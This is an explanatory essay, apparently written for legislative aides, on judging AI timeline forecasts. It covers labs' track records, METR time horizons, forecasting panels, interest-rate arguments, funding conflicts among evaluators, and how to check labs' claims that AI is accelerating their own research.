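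Amodei's forecast did not come true on time, even on the more generous reading. Seven months after he made it, the AI safety group Redwood Research estimated in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that AI was writing about half of the code that Anthropic's staff merged into shared projects, although a few teams had reached 90 percent. The estimate relied partly on private conversations with employees. Redwood read Amodei's words as implying about a 65 percent chance that the forecast would come true within six months. That gives him a Brier score of 0.42, worse than the 0.25 he would have received for saying 50 percent.

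Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 percent of its code contributions in September, 18 months after Amodei's forecast. Reaching 90 percent therefore took at most 4 times as long as the middle of his range. The company may have reached it well before September. Redwood had expected it to take 9 to 15 months, which would be 2 to 3.3 times as long as the middle of the range.

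Nobody has a reliable count of how much of the world's code AI writes. The blogger John Gruber saved Amodei's forecast for a year, expecting to laugh at it. He then wrote in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) that AI might well be producing 90 percent of new lines or more, and that Amodei's remarks had mainly been too facile.

Amodei's assessment of his own forecast may matter more than the delay. In the fall of 2025 he said the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When the interviewer asked whether he meant all the company's code, he said it was true of many teams but not uniformly. Redwood concluded that his off-the-cuff statements deserve little trust, but said it would believe precise claims in Anthropic's official technical documents. An aide can apply the same rule to any lab, and give more weight to a securities filing than to an interview.

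### Goals for automated research

In October 2025, Altman said it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) that it had met the first goal by its own measurements. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

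That makes the lateness about 1. But Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded the result. According to OpenAI's own data, over six months people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a human 4 to 8 hours. A grader who expected an intern to work alone for a day might have failed it. OpenAI could avoid this dispute in 2028 by publishing its test for the AI researcher now.

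Hassabis made a similar forecast about mathematics. In January 2025 he said that Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium Prize Problem and might do it within "a year or year and a half". OpenAI's Navier-Stokes solution came 20 months later. This gives the forecast a lateness of 1.3 if it is treated as being about AI in general, but it doesn't count as fulfilled if it is treated as being about DeepMind, because a rival produced the solution.

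Mayland's use of this statement is a good example of how to treat a forecaster who gains from the forecast. He considered whether Hassabis was exaggerating, decided to give the statement a lot of weight, and put the chance of an AI solution by 2030 at 40 percent, compared with the median expert's 20 percent. Mayland's figure looks better now, although the institute has not yet accepted a solution.

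Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI isn't due yet. Its definition requires Nobel-level ability in most disciplines, the use of any digital tool a person can use, and independent work lasting up to weeks. AI has passed the Nobel-level standard in mathematics, but that is only one discipline. In 2025, Redwood worried that Anthropic would be slow to admit a failed forecast. A journalist who wants to score the forecast should choose the tests and judges before early 2027.

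### *AI 2027*

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. In early 2026 they graded its numerical predictions for 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, which means it took about 1.5 times as long as predicted.

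AI 2027 overestimated some measures of progress and underestimated others. It predicted that AI would score 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted.

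Grading also required judgment. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete grew at 1.04 times the pace in one of the authors' models, but only 0.66 times the pace in their published graph, which contained an error. A strict scorer would use the published graph. Averaging all the predictions equally would have given a pace of 75 percent, but the authors preferred the lower figure because nearly half of the predictions concerned computing power. That choice made their forecast look worse, which is somewhat reassuring given that they graded it themselves. But they admitted that one of their correct descriptions was already true when they published it.

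Forecasters who had disagreed with the scenario provide a partial outside check on it. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had studied the models behind the scenario and predicted slower progress. A year later, one of the company's forecasters wrote that many of the scenario's specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality.

If progress continued at 65 percent of the predicted pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the authors moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. A legislature that takes two years to pass a law would gain little time from that correction.

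### Musk on self-driving cars

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, said almost every year from 2015 to 2025 that fully self-driving cars were about a year away. He was still forecasting them in 2025, so the wait after his 2019 forecast was at least six times as long as he had predicted. Tesla's buyers and investors had reason to care about the date, so he gained each time they believed him. A forecast that stays one year away for a decade is almost useless for judging when the technology will arrive, even if it eventually does.

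### Forecasts of slow progress

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and other subjects. Some were experts in these fields, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. They had little to gain from being believed about AI, but they badly underestimated its progress. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent. Their Brier scores for it, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst), are 0.95 and 0.84.

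Three other AI benchmarks, which tested mathematics, general knowledge and reading, had similar results. Across all four, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the experts gave them 24.6 percent.

Forecasts about the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, were even further off. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude in November 2026. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, notes that the central estimate on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, had been 2035 just days earlier. A month before that, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, adds that the Metaculus estimate had been in the 2040s as recently as July. He cautions that many users don't update their forecasts, so users as a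 whole probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than 2035, but nowhere near 2026.

Some skeptics described AI's limits without predicting when AI would overcome them. In June 2025 the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute said that AI was "very far away" from being able to say anything serious about the prize problems. OpenAI's solution came 15 months later. In September 2024 the AI critic Gary Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of misleading the public by suggesting that AI might one day solve the Riemann hypothesis. AI did so 26 months later. Without a predicted date, a reader can't score either man for lateness but can still record how long each limit lasted.

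### The scores compared

| Forecaster | Gains if believed? | Forecast | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2019 | Yes | Self-driving cars in about a year | Still forecasting them in 2025 | Lateness at least 6 |
| Hassabis, January 2025 | Yes | DeepMind solves a prize problem in 12–18 months | OpenAI solved one after 20 months | Lateness 1.3, for AI in general |
| Amodei, March 2025 | Yes | AI writes 90% of code in 3–6 months | At Anthropic, about half after 7 months and over 90% by month 18 | Lateness 1.6 to 4; Brier 0.42 |
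| Anthropic, March 2025 | Yes | Powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027 | Open | None yet |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Yes | AI research intern by September 2026 | Met, by its own grading | Lateness about 1 |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Somewhat | Milestones for 2025 | 65% of predicted pace, by its authors' grading | Lateness about 1.5 |
| Tournament, 2022 | Little | 2.3% (superforecasters) and 8.6% (experts) for olympiad gold | Happened in July 2025 | Brier 0.95 and 0.84 |
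| Clay Institute president, June 2025 | Little | AI "very far away" from the prize problems | OpenAI solved one after 15 months | No date to score |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Little | Riemann hypothesis settled in the 2040s | Proved after 4 months | Lateness under 0.03 |

The AI companies expected events too soon. Those in their resolved forecasts took between about one and four times as long as predicted. Forecasters with little to gain expected events too late, and their errors were larger, at least in mathematics. Someone who distrusted the labs in 2025 and relied on these forecasters instead would have been less prepared for 2026.

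### Traps in choosing and reading scores

A forecaster who gives ten events a 10 percent chance each should expect one of them to happen. If one does, the average Brier score is 0.09, which is very good. A critic who scores only that event will report 0.81. The surprises in mathematics attract attention because they happened, so they make cautious forecasters look worse than a complete list of their forecasts would.

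Over all 38 questions with known answers in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups were much too optimistic about climate technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. As individuals, they also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. That rule is a good benchmark for any lab's forecasts.

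Forecasters deserve credit for publishing every result. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its forecasts since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Even a complete record can overstate forecasters' skill if they choose easy predictions.

**Vague terms make forecasts hard to score.** In 2023, Amodei said that within two or three years AI might seem like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Critics have compared this with his later forecasts of a "country of geniuses" and accused him of postponing AGI. But the two forecasts describe very different abilities, and AI arguably reached the first on schedule. Amodei has also been vague about his own record, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a 2026 interview that progress had gone about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". A two-year error is small if the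 forecast was for 2040 but very large if it was for next year.

**Technical success and economic effect.** AI can write 90 percent of a company's code without making its engineers ten times as productive. Suppose writing code takes 40 percent of an engineer's time and AI cuts that to zero. The other 60 percent takes as long as before, so output rises by only two-thirds. Redwood guessed that engineers at a company with 90 percent AI-written code would be less than twice as productive, partly because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Similarly, driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in late 2024, but they made only 0.27 percent of American ride-hailing trips.

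AI's economic effects can also exceed forecasts when its technical progress falls short of them. Forecasters in a 2025 survey overestimated how well AI would do on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Benchmark and revenue forecasts therefore need to be scored separately.

### How much a short record can prove

Nine forecasts are too few to establish how biased anyone is. Three of the four resolved company forecasts came late. If forecasters were equally likely to be early or late, any given three would all be late one time in eight. The forecasts aren't independent either. The low estimates in the table all concern mathematics, so one unexpected advance in AI's mathematical ability made them all wrong. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, because without them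 nobody can tell whether events that a forecaster gives a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time.

The table also has no dated forecast from anyone who gains when lawmakers expect slow progress. An aide who hears from such a person should ask for a date or a probability and write down the answer.

A good short-term record is also weak evidence that a forecaster is right about larger questions. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risks to humanity. A lab that correctly forecasts how much code its AI will write next year may still be wrong about whether a takeoff will follow.

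The record of past forecasts can still provide a rough correction for planning. If events take between one and four times as long as AI companies predict, Amodei's forecast that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet in 6 to 12 months becomes a range of 6 months to 4 years. A law that takes two years to pass and another year to enforce might arrive in time if the true date is near the end of that range, but not if it is near the beginning.

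## Comparing the forecast with public evidence

A legislator's aide can also compare a lab's forecast, such as Amodei's June prediction of a "country of geniuses" within another year or two, with evidence anyone can examine. Public tests measure what AI can do now, panels of forecasters publish dates, and bond prices may reflect what investors expect. Getting a date from any of these requires an assumption about what happens next, and that assumption is worth finding and varying to see how far the date moves.

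### METR's time horizon

Forecasters often rely on the time horizon, a measurement from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The nonprofit collected tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then paid skilled professionals to do most of them and timed their work. An AI model attempts each task six times. Models usually fail more often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50 percent.

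A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, and models usually work several times faster. The model's 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each project, as a freelancer would be, and an employee who knew the project might have finished much sooner.

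*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure in March 2025, when horizons were doubling about every seven months. By May 2026 the best models were close to the limit of what the test could measure, and METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

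### From a week of work to a year of work

To turn a time horizon into a date, a forecaster has to choose a target and a doubling time. Kokotajlo's target for automating coding was a task that takes a person one year. Going from a 40-hour week to a work year of about 2,000 hours is a 50-fold increase, or about 5.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would reach the target in 20 months, in July 2028. But in January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196.5 days, or about 6.5 months, over the whole record since 2019. At that pace, the horizon would take three years to reach the target, in December 2029.

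| Task length needed | Doublings from 40 hours | Date if doubling takes 3.6 months | Date if doubling takes 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work month (170 hours) | 2.1 | July 2027 | January 2028 |
| One work year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | July 2028 | December 2029 |
| Three work years (6,000 hours) | 7.2 | January 2029 | October 2030 |

The same measurement supports dates more than three years apart. The choice of target horizon affects the date about as much as the doubling time does, and it is a matter of judgment because nobody has yet automated AI research and seen what horizon that requires. Kokotajlo's target also requires 80 percent success. If a model's 80 percent horizon is a fifth of its 50 percent horizon, this requirement adds another 8 months at the fast pace or 15 at the slow one.

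Errors in the starting point matter less. For its January update, METR (2026) measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's published data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would move the dates in the table by only four to eight months. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. It might change more if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, but ErnestScribbler could not check whether it had.

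It is harder to settle which doubling time to use. Recent experience supports the fast one. In January, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with an 80 percent chance that it would be under about 40. By March, Cotra thought this forecast was much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026), and the November figure is at the top of the January range.

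The fast pace may have had a temporary cause, which is the argument for expecting a slower one. A forum post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, calculated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It attributed this to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Companies could increase spending on it very quickly only while it was a small part of their budgets, so the post expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November.

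*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reports a statistical analysis of 228 tasks and 26 models, which found that tasks that take a person 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks that take 30. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 with little real improvement, while the same tenfold rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours is much harder. Early models gained some of their doublings through such easy gains, so a trend line fitted to those years may be a poor guide to later ones.

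### From test tasks to real work

Most of METR's original tasks have answers a computer can check. Much of AI research depends on judgments that a computer can't check, such as deciding which experiment is worth a month of effort. The November update included some tasks of this kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But they are improving at this kind of work too. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

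The writer Ramez Naam (2026) tries to measure the gap between tests and jobs in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from OpenAI and Google on the work their own employees give to AI. At 80 percent success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, real work would be five doublings behind the tests, or 18 months at the fast pace. Naam thinks the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer.

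These figures deserve some extra weight because they make the companies' own products look worse. But employees choose the tasks, and people tend to attempt harder tasks when they get better tools, so a horizon measured this way could stay flat while the models improve. Some of the assigned tasks may also have been impossible for anyone.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on a fixed set of 240 real, paid freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis. The projects had taken people nearly 30 hours on average. Human judges decided whether a client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the professional's. The best agent passed 2.5 percent of the time in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

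That is a large increase in about a year, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that AI improves only on artificial tests. But any date forecast from it depends on the shape of the curve. If the score keeps rising by about 3 points a month, it will reach 90 percent in early 2028. If the ratio of successes to failures keeps multiplying at the same rate, it will do so by late summer 2027. Even a score of 90 percent would leave open whether AI could do work that depends on colleagues, repeated conversations with a client, or months of context.

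### Computing power and the feedback loop

Epoch AI, a research group, measures the resources used to build AI as well as what the resulting systems can do. Sevilla and Roldán estimated for Epoch in 2024 that the computation used to train frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. Computing power depends on budgets and chip production, so it is easier to project than ability. But someone who knows how much computation companies will use in 2029 still has to guess how much is enough for human-level AI.

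Epoch also combines scores from many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR used this index to estimate that AI progress at Anthropic had become about twice as fast, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. That assessment relies on evidence from inside the company, but its conclusion was public, and several forecasters shortened their timelines because of it.

A higher speed doesn't by itself imply a takeoff. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides recursive self-improvement into three links. Better AI has to do more research work, more research work has to produce more total progress even if the supply of chips stays fixed, and that progress has to make AI better again. Davidson took the METR estimate as strong evidence that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then accelerate until it reached superintelligence.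 The second link could fail if researchers run out of computing power for experiments. A lab that forecasts takeoff from its current speed assumes that all three links hold.

### Panels, forecasting sites and surveys

Another approach is to ask people for dates directly. LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, regularly surveys a few hundred experts on AI, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In its first results, published in November 2025, the median expert expected AI's effect by 2040 to be comparable to that of electricity or the car. The panel also considered a scenario for 2030 in which AI outdoes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. On average, the experts expected 23 percent of the panel to say in 2030 that this scenario best matched events.

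On that evidence, a legislator could call Amodei's forecast a minority view among experts, but hardly a fringe one. The panel's first answers came before the advances of 2026, but LEAP asks the same people repeatedly, so an aide should look up the newest wave of answers instead of quoting the first.

Metaculus publishes a running average of its users' forecasts. Sarma and colleagues report that its forecast for AGI moved from about 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025. How useful these dates are depends on how each question defines AGI. One of the site's AGI questions requires a system that can, among other things, assemble a model car. Slow progress in robotics could therefore keep the question from resolving for years after AI had automated research, and takeoff might happen in the meantime.

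Forecasts can depend heavily on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers gave 2047 as the date when machines would outperform people at every task. When they asked about every occupation instead, the median answer was 2116. The two dates should be close, because occupations are made of tasks. Sarma and colleagues add that different wordings of the same definition can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

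A date of 2047 is therefore very weak evidence against a short timeline, but the direction of change is more informative. In 2022, the same two questions produced dates 13 and 48 years later than in the more recent survey. The researchers shortened their estimates under both wordings within about a year, so odd wording can't explain the change.

### What interest rates imply

Bond prices offer a test that doesn't depend on what anyone says about AI. In 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would be high, whether investors expected AI to go well or badly. People who expect to be either much richer or dead in ten years have less reason to save now, so borrowers would have to offer more interest to attract lenders.

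A simple version of the standard formula shows the size of the effect:

real interest rate = impatience + expected growth in consumption + yearly chance of extinction

If impatience is 1 percent and people expect growth of 2 percent a year and no catastrophe, the real rate is 3 percent. If they expect growth of 10 percent instead, the rate is 11 percent. If they expect growth of 2 percent but also a 5 percent chance each year that everyone dies, it is 8 percent. Long-term real rates in early 2023 were below 2 percent. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that either transformative AI was not coming in the next few decades or the market was badly wrong. If the market was wrong, they argued, people with short timelines could profit by betting on higher rates.

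There are several replies:

- **Investors may not have been paying attention.** Nvidia's share price rose many times over after early 2023, so the market had underestimated even the ordinary commercial value of AI.
- **The bet is unattractive.** Someone who is right about takeoff in 2029 could lose money every year until 2028. If AI kills everyone, the winnings are worthless unless the trader collects and spends them first.
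- **Fear can increase saving.** Workers who expect AI to take their jobs but don't expect extinction may put more money aside, which pushes interest rates down.
- **Other things move interest rates.** Government deficits can raise them, and so can heavy borrowing to build data centers, so a rise would not prove that investors expect a takeoff.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term bond yields typically fell around major model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. Under the simple theory, yields should rise if a release makes investors expect faster growth. So investors may have drawn a different conclusion from those releases, or the theory may leave out something important.

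The test does help interpret the high share prices of AI companies. A lab can be worth a trillion dollars because investors expect it to sell a lot of software in an economy that grows at its usual pace. If its chief executive cites the share price as proof that the market expects a takeoff, a journalist should ask why long-term interest rates don't reflect that expectation. But low rates are only modest evidence that a takeoff is far off, because investors have no special knowledge of AI research.

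### Two individual forecasters

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, used to think superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. His new forecast assumes that AI will progress in AI research as it has in mathematics, and METR's judgment tasks give some reason to doubt that.

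Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. He put the chance of an intelligence explosion that would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent. Erdil is skeptical of short timelines, but he still gives the labs a one in five chance of being right. A legislator who quoted only the 2040 date would omit that chance, which matters most for a law about catastrophic risk.

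Both Patel and Erdil have commercial interests in AI. Patel's podcast sells advertising, including to AI companies, and depends on interviews with the people who run them. Erdil co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that builds simulated work environments in which AI companies can train their models. Mechanize gains if customers believe that AI can automate most jobs, but only after years of the kind of training it sells. TechCrunch reported in 2025 that Patel was one of its investors. That might give him a reason to support Erdil's view, but he published a forecast that contradicts it, which counts in his favor. He also gave up some credit for his earlier, longer forecasts by changing his mind in public.

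### Who pays for the evidence

An organization that isn't a company can still depend on one. Readers can look for such dependence by checking who funds the organization, what it needs from the labs, where its staff come from and where they go next, and who decides what it may publish.

The best-known dispute over a benchmark concerned FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI released in November 2024. OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but some of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know this. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent of the problems, when earlier models had solved about 2 percent. Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in its paper only after this announcement.

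Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director at the time, said that its contract with OpenAI had prevented it from disclosing the partnership earlier, and that it should have negotiated harder. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. The public version of o3 scored about 10 percent when Epoch tested it in April 2025. OpenAI had tested a different version and probably used more computing power, so the lower score isn't evidence of cheating. But a reader who saw the 25 percent figure in December couldn't easily have known that the company with the best score had also paid for the test. Epoch later published more about who funds and owns the benchmark, which helps readers decide how much to trust the scores.

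Donors pay for METR's work, but it relies on AI labs for some of its access to models. METR says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and free use. A lab that disliked its findings could withdraw both. METR could still test public models, and it decides when to publish those results, but it has less control when it studies a model before release. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) worked under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit its summary.

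| Source | Who pays | Ties to AI companies | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Donors | Free access to models; a contributor to the original paper moved to Anthropic | METR, for public models |
| Epoch AI | Donors and some commercial work | OpenAI funded FrontierMath; three former staff founded Mechanize | Epoch, subject to its contracts |
| Remote Labor Index | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Scale sells data to labs, and Meta owns almost half of it | Its creators, though labs also publish scores |
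| LEAP | Donors | Some panelists work at AI companies | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Metaculus | Grants and paid tournaments | Users may have undisclosed interests | Metaculus, by a set formula |
| Bond prices | Nobody | Investors may own AI shares | Nobody |

Many of the donors are the same. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has supported Epoch AI, Metaculus, the Forecasting Research Institute and AI Impacts, which ran the survey of researchers. Its main funders are Cari Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, who has invested in Anthropic, as Erickson pointed out. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

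Funding from people who own Anthropic shares creates a conflict of interest, because the forecasts could make those shares more valuable, but the groups' published work suggests that the money hasn't determined their results. Superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent, far below what most people in AI safety believe. Epoch employed Erdil for years while he argued for long timelines. A funder who wanted only alarming forecasts would have been unhappy with both. Selection is harder to rule out, because a funder who worries about AI is more likely to support people who think the question is urgent enough to study.

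Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict. However, language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first draft of their own report. RAND's researchers checked the text and found no sign that the models' errors pushed it in one direction.

### Why many sources may count as few

Sarma and colleagues also write that surveys, forecasting sites and models based on computing power have all moved toward earlier dates, and that agreement between independent methods strengthens the signal. But the methods are only partly independent. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says researchers, businesspeople and journalists widely share METR's chart, and notes that the AI Futures Project called it the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. Metaculus users and survey respondents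 see the same chart. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* page republishes METR's results, and METR used Epoch's index to estimate the speed of progress at Anthropic.

In November 2026, after METR published its estimate for Anthropic, the AI Futures Project's forecasters all moved their predicted arrival of a superhuman AI researcher to 2027 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Davidson shortened his timelines the same week, and Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the report had moved many people toward shorter timelines. These forecasters were responding to one study, even though a journalist could honestly report that one after another now expected AI to automate its own research soon. In that study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic had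 redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Counting those forecasts separately can badly mislead a legislator. In the earlier example, a disinterested expert's forecast of "soon" has a likelihood ratio of 4, so one such forecast raises a 30 percent estimate to 63 percent. Three experts who reached that forecast independently would raise the same 30 percent estimate to 96 percent. But if the second and third only repeat what they learned from the first, the estimate should stay at 63 percent.

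Most cases lie somewhere in between. If several forecasters are equally accurate, and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is *r*, then *n* of them are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasters are worth 1.8, and no number of them is ever worth more than 2. Nobody knows the real correlation among AI forecasters, but they read the same blogs, take money from the same donors and often work at each other's organizations, so it is unlikely to be small.

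Forecasters who share data can still check each other's reasoning. Because METR publishes its data and code, Fithian and ErnestScribbler could find weaknesses in its measure without having to trust METR. Disagreement among friends and colleagues is also more informative than agreement, since they have many reasons to end up with the same view. Erdil gave his 2040 date three weeks after METR published its estimate, to an audience that mostly expected an earlier date.

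An aide can group the forecasts by the evidence they rest on and count each group once. Forecasts based on METR's tasks form one group, those based on a lab's internal data form another, and those based on the Remote Labor Index and on bond prices form two more. A new forecast in an existing group should change the aide's estimate only if its interpretation of the evidence is better than those already in the group.

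## Checking claims that rest on company secrets

The best recent argument for a fast takeoff is that AI has begun to speed up the research that produces better AI. The evidence is in the labs' training records and unreleased models. A legislator's aide can't check it against a public benchmark, and the companies that hold it have a stake in what people conclude.

### What the labs report about themselves

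Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models rated how much of it Claude had led.

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that the lab's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate, and that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind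 chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

These accounts could all be true. Kavukcuoglu may have been describing newer models than the October report covered, and AI's share of the work is not the same as the speed of progress. Suppose a lab's researchers run 100 experiments a month, and AI starts running another 35 that nobody would have bothered with before. AI then leads 35 of 135 experiments, or 26 percent, though the lab may be learning hardly any faster. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog objects to such measures because having AI changes what work a company does.

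Anthropic's August report on the risks of its models may have understated how much AI was speeding up research, which suggests that labs don't always exaggerate the speed-up. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR read the private version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of its indicators.

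The factor of two mattered because of Anthropic's own safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic reaches a threshold of "dramatic" acceleration when its models improve at twice their fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In November, Anthropic said in its stock prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it had already done so. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

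A company that would rather not trigger its own rules benefits from a figure below two, while one that wants investors or lawmakers to expect a takeoff benefits from a high figure. A useful check therefore has to work whichever answer the company would prefer.

### What a check would need

Someone who wants to verify a claim about secret research needs five things:

1. **Measures defined in advance**, so that nobody can choose the most flattering one afterward.
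2. **Raw data**, including records the company did not select.
3. **Pay and tenure that the company does not control**, so that an unwelcome finding can't cost evaluators their jobs.
4. **Freedom to publish**, including findings the company dislikes.
5. **A consequence for false reports**, large enough to matter to a company worth over a trillion dollars.

Defining the measures is the hardest technical problem, because the easiest things to count are poor measures of how fast research is moving. The amount of code a lab writes is one example, because faster coding doesn't speed up the rest of a researcher's work. Readers of a post by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, considered a lab where that other work takes half of researchers' time. If such a lab writes much more than twice as much code as before, it is either speeding up the other work too or writing a lot of code it hardly needs.

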